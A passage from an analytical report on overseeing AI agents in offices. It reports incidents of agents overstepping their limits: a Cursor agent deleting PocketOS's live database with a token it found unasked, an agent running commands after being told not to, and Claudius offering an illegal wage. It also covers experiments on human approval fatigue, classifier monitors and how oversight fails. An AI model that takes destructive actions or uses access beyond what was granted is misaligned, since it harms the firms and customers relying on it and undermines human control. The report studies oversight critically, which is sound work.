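Agents in working offices stay for months, deal with the same people every day and sometimes act without being asked, which hardly any experiment allows. But unlike the ALEX-3 experiment, a working office has no planted errors for researchers to count. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, logs of how people use agents, and companies' and workers' reports about themselves. Researchers can learn from interviews why somebody stopped trusting an agent, and from logs how often people let one run, but neither source directly shows whether the agent's work was right.

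### Google's Team Agent

Qadri and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of an agent as a team member, examining a system called Team Agent at their own company. More than 20 teams used it, including research, product and technical support. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses, about five per team per working day if every team had it throughout. It summarised discussions, answered questions, scheduled meetings and filed bug reports, both on request and unprompted.

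Team Agent had its own account, so people could share files with it as they would with a new colleague. Each team had a separate copy with its own memory, and every member signed a consent form before the agent joined. People could limit what it read and whom it contacted in several ways.

| Control | Who set it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default access | The team's administrator | Determined which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open |
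| File sharing | Individual members | Gave the agent access to a particular file, or withdrew it |
| Allow list for direct messages | The team | Let the agent start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them |
| #NoAgent tag | The team | Stopped the agent from reading a message, document or bug report |
| Separation of private chats | The developers | Kept what someone told the agent privately out of group conversations |

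These controls mostly govern reading and messaging, so the agent could still create a document or schedule a meeting in response to something it had seen in the chat.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews show what kinds of problem arose but not how common they were.

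The agent's core developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group of researchers, who joined after the agent was already in use, designed the study, ran the interviews and analysed them. The developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. Everyone involved worked for the same company, so some users may have withheld criticism, but the results are unflattering enough that this doesn't seem to have biased them much in the agent's favour.

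### Rules that nobody had written down

Team Agent often made mistakes about how its teams worked. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it cited old notes as settled policy and flagged differences between versions of a document as contradictions. One user said developers arrived in the morning to many notifications about these comments, which distracted them from their work. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which executives don't normally fix.

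In the most instructive case, someone had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the owner said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. It was allowed to open the file, and no access rule prohibited sharing it. A human colleague would probably have understood that the poster wasn't ready. The #NoAgent tag would have prevented this, but only if the owner had foreseen the need to use it.

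Stricter rules also caused problems. Because the developers had separated private chats from group ones, users could not tell the agent something in confidence and have it act on that in the group, as they might with a human project manager. Where one copy of the agent served several channels, people worried instead that something it learned among 20 people might reach a channel of 1,500.

The agent could also make people less attentive to one another. When someone asked for help in the chat and the agent responded first, colleagues sometimes assumed that somebody was dealing with the request. One user called this a "bystander effect", and it could happen even when the agent's response was unhelpful.

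The agent's initiative was valuable too. It found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. It also retrieved a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which the technical lead then approved.

### Teammate, tool or intern

Users disagreed about what Team Agent was. One said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another team gave it a name and female pronouns. When an engineering lead told it in a team-wide channel to "stop talking", it sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and another user concluded that the agent had feelings.

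The developers had instructed the agent to be friendly and sociable, so people were partly reacting to a persona that different instructions would have changed. Some trusted it more because it was warm. Others found its emojis and praise fake, or were alarmed when it privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke.

They also disagreed about the agent's rank. One user compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some resented being nudged by software, which fits the surveys on AI bosses, while others wanted the agent to challenge them. One manager thought it could usefully object to a manager's bad behaviour when nobody else dared to.

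These disagreements matter in practice because if nine people can instruct an agent, the team has to decide whose instruction it should follow when two conflict, and who is responsible for the result. Qadri and colleagues recommend that organisations settle this explicitly. An administrator who chooses the agent's folders may not be a named owner.

### Autonomy that users thought it should earn

Many of the complaints were about timing. Team Agent had a lot of freedom from the first day, whereas a junior employee usually gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. One user said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another began ignoring the agent early on, which left it little chance to make a better impression. In response, one team treated it as a new hire and kept it to low-stakes work in internal chats, where they could correct its mistakes.

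Qadri and colleagues recommend designing for this, so that a team gives an agent more freedom gradually. They did not test the idea, and their interviews suggest a difficulty. Users said the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, a combination they rarely saw in people. A person who is very good at debugging usually also knows not to tag the vice-president. With an agent, one skill is weaker evidence of another, so a team needs a separate record for each kind of task to judge how far to trust it. Fifty accurate bug reports might justify letting the agent file bugs unprompted, but not letting it message people about their tone.

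An agent's permissions can also cause problems when people don't know that somebody granted them. One user complained that nobody on the team had agreed to receive direct messages from the agent, although it could send them only to people on an allow list set by the administrator.

Several users felt watched. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent couldn't see, and one suspected that their team was using the team chat less. The researchers did not measure whether chat use fell. A company could check fairly easily by comparing how many messages people sent each other before and after it added the agent, ideally against teams that never had one.

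### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. In the table, a turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

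| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve more and interrupt more than new users. Anthropic explains that new users check actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight, because only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupted for these reasons in the same proportions, they corrected the agent in only about 3% of turns.

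It is also hard to know how much individuals changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

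For agents that other organisations had built on Claude, the analysis covers individual actions. People were involved in up to 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only up to 67% on the most complex. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, and few people will approve them all, even though a firm designing oversight from scratch would probably want people more involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for the lower involvement by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

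### Earned trust or inattention

People who automatically approve more of an agent's actions may have learned that it is reliable, or may just be tired of being asked. Some evidence from Anthropic's staff supports the first explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether it had succeeded.

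The evidence for inattention is stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving. According to another Anthropic analysis, average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, which is ample time for this fatigue to develop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show whether they reviewed the requests carefully, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they were not approving everything out of habit. But people can reject a safe plan because they want something else, and they have less reason to hold a preference about a routine command, so the plan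 rejections don't show how carefully they reviewed permission requests.

A better test of oversight is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

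The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The fall over time may also be partly due to selection, because testers who clicked without reading would have reached their fiftieth request sooner. Even so, with a catch rate of 5%, the approval step provided almost no protection.

Anthropic used the study to argue for replacing most of these requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

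| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. Having a person like these testers check commands alongside the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

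Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product and wanted to change its default. It also does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Among sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The difference may not be due to the mode, because the sample included only flagged sessions and users had chosen their own mode.

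Other data could help to tell trust from inattention.

| Data | If users have learned when to trust the agent | If they have stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous requests | They refuse most of them, even late in a session | They refuse few, and fewer as the session goes on |
| Approvals by level of risk | They let safe actions through and stop at risky ones | They approve both at much the same rate |
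| Time spent on each request | Longer when the request is unusual | Equally short for all of them |
| Behaviour after an error or a new model | They check more closely for a while | They carry on as before |

The experiment covers the first row, and its result favours inattention. For the second row, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives an example of good judgement. It describes Kai, an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. When Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he switches back and looks at each review himself. Kai is a satisfied user whom the company chose to feature, but his rule is sensible because a mistake in someone else's project is harder to undo.

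Approval logs will also become harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If approvals fell in September, the drop would mostly reflect people keeping the default setting.

### How Anthropic divides its own work

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes teams of people setting the strategy and Claude carrying out the work. The company's own programming already seems to work this way. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September.

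Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is compatible with Claude's higher share of the company's coding. A researcher who chooses what to test, has Claude write all the code and then interprets the results herself adds to Claude's share of the coding but probably not to the share of research it leads.

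Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work. The paper also proposes ways for the public to follow what AI companies do internally. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the work reached the top level, at which AI needs no human involvement.

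Claude was rating its own contribution, so it may have overestimated its role, or it may have missed the conversations in which people made the important decisions, since many of those leave no record. METR, an outside non-profit evaluator, has since examined AI's role at the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of this assessment on trust too.

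Anthropic uses both software and human reviewers to oversee its agents. According to IT之家, the agents made over a billion decisions in August. Software checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority went to people.

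The 50 transcripts that people review are one in 2,000 of those flagged. Staff also see other work by the agents as they use it. But whether human review catches problems that individual staff miss depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks the transcripts. Anthropic could test the ranking by having people read 50 randomly chosen flagged transcripts that were not at the top of the list and count how many should have been.

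### What one person can check

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one researcher and dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. At one line per second, eight hours a day, the researcher would have needed about 450 days to read the code.

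The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to check the steps by hand. People still have to make sure that the statement proved really is Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the definitions it uses mean what mathematicians mean by them. That is a far smaller job, though it takes expertise.

People also had to organise the work. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of those were ready to prove.

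Two months later, Martin described a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped it. People had given the agents 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project in advance, so they had a considerable head start. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another system monitored all the agents' actions.

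Most offices have no automatic checker like Lean, the proof assistant. Suppose one person supervises 40 agents that each complete ten documents a day, and checking a document properly takes six minutes. In an eight-hour day she can check 80 of the 400 documents. If 2% of the documents contain a serious error, there are eight such errors a day. If she picks documents at random and catches 60% of the errors in those she reads, she will find about one of the eight.

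A supervisor with 1,000 agents would have 29 seconds a day for each. That is too little to supervise them individually, but she could still decide what they may do, investigate the cases that software flags, and check a random sample to estimate how often they go wrong. She could also look for parts of the work that a computer can check completely. In accounts payable, software can verify that an invoice's total adds up and that its price matches the order, but it can't verify that the 40 chairs on an invoice arrived unless somebody has counted them.

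### When checking comes last

People can fall behind with far fewer agents than that. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) describe a session at their company in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*. Twelve researchers, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could freely use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. A silent observer in each team recorded how people used AI and what they did with its output.

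All three teams reported that AI produced material faster than they could assess it. Two admitted that they had continued without vetting it. One team responded by banning AI from the design of its experiment, where a mistake would have been hard to undo.

The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted one output as it was, modified five and rejected none, and for the other 27 (82%) the observers recorded no decision. People may have checked those outputs and decided privately, or the observers may have had too much to write down. The log probably also missed much of what happened on individual screens, since 33 interactions is suspiciously few for 12 people working for 100 minutes.

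The second problem arose because the researchers talked to their AIs separately, so each AI lacked the information that colleagues had given to theirs. In one team, Claude drafted a summary full of acronyms that other members didn't understand. Another team lost time waiting for a dataset that colleagues were still choosing. When asked what they would change, the teams wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

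Sankaran and Banerjee do not attribute all of this to AI, because the study had no comparison group working without it and a 100-minute deadline would rush anyone. Participants can credibly report that they skipped checks, but not how many errors got through as a result, and nobody scored the papers. During the session, an automated system also wrote a complete draft on the same problem without human help. Nobody scored that draft either, so it shows only that producing a paper had become quick.

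A shared agent is the obvious remedy for private conversations, and simulations give it some support. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), simulated users carried out everyday tasks with a shared resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Where the agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and clearly stating priorities helped.

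Real users, unlike simulated ones, sometimes mind being watched, as Team Agent's users showed when they moved their conversations about hiring elsewhere. An agent that sees everything the team writes could have told the sprint teams who was still choosing the dataset, but only if people kept writing where the agent could see it.

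## Companies that gave agents staff roles, and incidents with agents

Few companies have let researchers examine their agents as closely as Google did. Most public accounts of agents in staff roles come from the companies that use them, the suppliers that sell them and, when something goes wrong, the people who lost data or customers. These accounts are easier to compare with the same questions in mind: what the agent was for, what it could access, what it decided alone, who could have stopped it, and who was accountable for the result.

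### BNY's digital employees

*Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025) reported that BNY, the Bank of New York Mellon, had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers by June 2025. The bank had designed them for two jobs, fixing security weaknesses in code and validating payment instructions, and ran a few dozen copies for each. Each copy worked within a single team, so none had broad access to the bank's information.

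Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026, describes the payments job step by step.

1. The agent reads the address on a cross-border payment, which might give the city only as "York".
2. It queries a mapping service to work out whether this is the York in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code and corrects the payment.
4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

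The agent decides alone which York the address means, but it does not release the payment. Similarly, BNY's coding agents write a patch and pass it to a manager for approval, and another agent drafts replies to clients that a manager reads before they go out. BNY's *Annual Report 2025* says its digital employees operate "autonomously", but in these examples they work unprompted without having the final say. They have less authority than many junior clerks, although they have an employee number, an avatar and, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), performance reviews.

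The bank also has fewer of them than the publicity might suggest. It counted over 100 in October 2025 and 134 in its annual report. By August 2026 it had over 140, according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026). That is roughly one for every 300 human employees, and if the bank still counts each copy separately, they may do only a few different jobs.

Microsoft reports that payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. It does not say whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, the reviewer has very little time to notice that the agent chose the wrong York. Otherwise, the bank saves less time than it appears to.

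At one point, reviewers were sending back some of the payments agent's work. Microsoft attributes this to habits left over from the old process, not to errors by the agent. That may be right, but rejections are one of the few signs that an agent is making mistakes. If a team trains its reviewers to reject less, its approval rate will rise even if the agent doesn't improve.

Several people could stop one of these agents. OpenAI (2025) describes one board that reviews how a proposed AI system would use data and another that reviews the system again before release. After that, each agent has a supervisor. One manager who answered for agents' results was Rachel Lewis, the head of payment operations, whom Picker and Shah (2026) interviewed for *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*. She oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people, so she presumably relied on others to check the agents' work.

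Microsoft's and OpenAI's case studies of BNY mention no payment that an agent got wrong and a reviewer missed. Both companies supply the bank, and its chief executive recently joined OpenAI's board. BNY could provide better evidence by planting wrong country codes and counting how many its reviewers catch. This test would be especially useful because, in the ALEX-3 experiment, managers whose firms list agents on organisation charts checked an "AI employee" less well.

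### Lattice's employee records

Lattice, which sells personnel software, tried to turn this kind of arrangement into a product but gave up within three days. On 9 July 2024, its chief executive announced that Lattice would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records (Franklin, 2024, *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*). Customers would be able to assign an agent goals, performance measures, access to systems and a manager. An illustration in the announcement showed a sales agent called Piper on an organisational chart.

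Critics objected that Lattice was equating software with people. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI 'workers'* that technology executives complained that the plan disrespected the humanity of real employees. On 12 July, Lattice added a note to its announcement saying that it would no longer pursue digital workers in the product.

Franklin later said the plan was meant to put a person in charge of each agent and make that person accountable for it. In HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout* (2024), she said agents would have had a separate type of record and a different colour on the chart. But her announcement had said that customers would onboard and manage digital workers "just as any person would be", so the critics' reading of it was largely accurate.

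The product never launched, so the case provides no evidence of what such agents would have had access to or decided. It does suggest that a sensible record of who is responsible for what can fail because of its name. It is weaker evidence of how employees would have reacted, because the protest came from people on LinkedIn and elsewhere who had read an announcement. Personnel managers seemed more receptive. According to Franklin, Lattice had asked its community of more than 22,000 of them about digital workers, and over half said they were already planning to hire such workers.

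A manager's name on a record is also only useful if the manager can control the agent. If Piper's manager could not switch it off or change which customers it emailed, the record would only show whom to blame.

### Project Vend

From 2025, Anthropic and the AI company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff and often tried to trick it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler. It reports that the shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

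Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared after Claudius got newer models, a web browser, customer records and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still could not make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. However, Anthropic changed many things at once, and staff were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

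The second phase also included a small test of one agent supervising another, an arrangement some executives in Capgemini's survey expected. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, who set targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Cash refused over 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item. In one message to Claudius, Cash made a $63.55 subtraction error when working out how far the shop was from its quarterly sales target.

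Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots, so Cash's approval was a weak second check. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until another employee told it that it had no authority to hire. The approval step for purchases limited Claudius's spending but did not stop it from making promises. In a real business, a customer or applicant might have relied on such a promise before anyone withdrew it.

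Anthropic's staff delivered goods, stocked the shelves and sorted out disputes, and the two companies presumably bore the losses. The stakes were low and many customers were looking for weaknesses, so the shop is a better guide to how such an agent can fail than to how profitable it would be elsewhere. Andon Labs has since opened a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna controls hiring, stocking and design, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

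### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The hosting company, Railway, gave its account through an employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of what happened.

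1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains.
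4. It used the token to send Railway a single command. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately.
5. The volume held the live data. Its backups disappeared from view at the same time.

It took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

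Railway was able to recover the data because it also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Crane had alerted the company within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether it could recover anything. Leib reported that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had spoken to Crane. The agent caused the deletion, but the outage lasted so long mainly because Crane's request was slow to reach someone who could deal with it.

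The two accounts differ most on the token. Crane says that every Railway token gives complete control of an account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, although Railway's website did not make it obvious which to choose. But the narrower tokens he lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action. If the domains belonged to the live system, a token for that system could presumably still have deleted its database. Crane therefore overstates his complaint, but Abdelwahab does not really answer it.

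Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, but did not mention databases. A human engineer would have understood that the same caution applied to databases, much as a human colleague would have known not to share the unfinished poster in Google's study.

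No single person or company took responsibility for the whole incident. PocketOS and its customers did the emergency work. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full access, but Railway also changed its system. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion made this way, as they already did for deletions made on its website.

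### Judgement, permissions and approval

Two other incidents involved Cursor. Fortune reported that its AI support agent, "Sam", gave customers a wrong answer. Some customers then said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and a co-founder apologised. According to Crane, in December 2025 a user told a Cursor coding agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to make the agent wait for approval. Crane was in dispute with Cursor when he described this case, so it deserves more caution than the others.

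People often describe all such incidents as an agent "going rogue", but they combine different failures.

| Incident | The agent's judgement | Its permissions | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Assumed that the volume held only test data | Could use a token for the whole account | None before the deletion |
| Claudius's onion contract | Missed a legal ban | Could negotiate but not pay | Another agent approved, then a person objected |
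| Claudius's job offer | Offered an illegal wage | Had no authority to hire, but could still make offers | None before the offer |
| Cursor's support answer | Gave customers wrong information | Could reply to customers directly | Apparently none |
| Cursor's planning mode | Ran commands after an instruction not to | Could still run them | Failed because of a bug |

Three separate failures contributed to the harm at PocketOS, and fixing any one of them would have prevented it. An agent with better judgement would have asked Crane before deleting anything. Even with bad judgement, the agent would have done no damage if it had not found a token that could delete live data. And if Railway had already delayed deletions, Crane could have reversed this one when he noticed it.

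They are not equally dependable. Crane was already using what he considered the best model available and had given it written safety rules. A newer model might make such a mistake less often, but he would have no easy way to know how much less. Limits on access and delayed deletion work whatever the reason for the mistake, although the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes, but a payment sent to the wrong York might go unnoticed until the recipient complained.

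An ordinary approval step might not have saved the database, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume held live data. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though those commands were more obviously dangerous than this one. Crane suggests making a person type the volume's name, which is better because they would at least know what they were about to delete.

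Permissions are also harder to check than they seem. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says that the developer gave the model access to the live system. In Crane's account, PocketOS gave it access only by leaving a token where the agent could find it. A review of the agent's official permissions might have found nothing wrong, because the agent could do anything allowed by any password or token it could reach.

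The two agents that answer customers illustrate how an approval step can delay replies but reduce the harm from mistakes. BNY's agent drafts a reply for a manager to read, while Cursor's seems to have answered on its own. BNY's clients may have to wait some hours for an answer, although Microsoft says they used to wait days. Cursor's customers got answers sooner, but some of them left. Two cases at very different companies don't prove that the review made the difference, but a review would have given someone at Cursor a chance to notice the mistake.

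### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

When Crane reported the deletion, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". One well-documented case is enough to refute a belief like that. Other firms can also learn from it what to look for, such as forgotten tokens on their own machines. But they can't estimate from it how likely the same failure is, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble or how many similar failures stayed private.

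The same number of publicly known incidents can result from very different incident rates. Suppose that two cases of agents deleting live databases become public in a month. If one in five such deletions becomes public and agents carried out 100 million tasks that month, the rate is one deletion per 10 million tasks. If only one in 100 becomes public and agents carried out a million tasks, the rate is one per 5,000.

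The failures that people hear about are also unusual. The PocketOS deletion was sudden and obvious, and the founder of a small company had good reason to publicise it while trying to recover his data. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A bank whose agent had misdirected a payment would probably prefer to settle it quietly. Small mistakes that nobody notices go unreported, even though together they may cost a company more than one deletion like PocketOS's.

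Successes also go unreported. An agent that finds mismatched credentials and asks what to do does not make the news. Companies choose which successes to publish, and repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reported an 80% fall in open investigations at BNY, five months after a Microsoft case study gave the same figure. The article cites that case study, so the two are not independent evidence.

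The same happens with failures. The AI Incident Database lists several press articles about the deletion of PocketOS's database, but they describe one event and rely heavily on one man's post. Corrections are also slow to reach other accounts, or never do. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public register of incidents, reports "significant data loss", whereas Railway says it recovered everything. Leib reports the recovery correctly but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

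To measure how often its agents cause incidents, a firm has to record their ordinary work as well as the incidents. It could log every deletion its agents attempt in a month, including those that people or software block, and have someone check a random sample of the deletions that went through. Anthropic's figure of one blocked action in about 47,000 is closer to such a rate than any case report because it includes the actions that went through, but it doesn't show how many of those should have been blocked.

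## Written rules for overseeing agents

A firm can set written rules in advance for who may stop an agent, which actions need approval and who is responsible for the result. Governments have started to write such rules too, but few yet bind a firm whose agent pays invoices. The EU's law on human oversight takes effect only in December 2027 and probably won't cover such an agent. Singapore's guidance is voluntary, and the US is still collecting comments on its standards.

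### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many that manage workers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Older guides give the original date of 2 August 2026 because the law that postponed the duty took effect only on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports.

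artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* lists workplace uses of AI: to hire people, to decide on their terms of work, promotion and dismissal, to monitor or evaluate them, and to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples.

| AI system | Does Article 14 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants for recruiters, who can overrule it | Yes | The ranking is a main input to the decision |
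| Shares out a law firm's work using associates' billing hours and responsiveness to emails | Yes | It affects their working conditions and careers |
| Finds times for job interviews | No, exempt | It has no influence on who gets the job |
| Tracks parcels and reports problems to the employee in charge | No | It supports workers and doesn't evaluate them |

The accounts-payable agent Heath Ledger most resembles the parcel tracker, since it compares records and reports mismatches to somebody who can deal with them. It would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, which aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than a firm's finances. That could change if the firm used the agent's records to rate clerks on how quickly they answered the agent's questions. Firms outside the EU may also have to comply. Faegre Drinker gives the example of a US company whose recruitment tool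 assesses candidates in the EU.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced
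- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 14 does not require anyone to approve individual decisions, except in remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. The duty to stay aware of over-reliance is especially hard to verify, and awareness may not help much, since the worker in the model by Huang and colleagues skips checks even though she knows the AI's error rate.

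Article 14 mostly concerns how the provider designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it. This list does not include time, unless "support" covers it. The employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

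### Guidance from Singapore and the US

Singapore's guidance fits Heath Ledger better because it is specifically about agents and covers any kind of work. MDDI announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

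The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) came out in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises firms to consider how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends partly on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Mistakes become more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks and exposure to outside systems.

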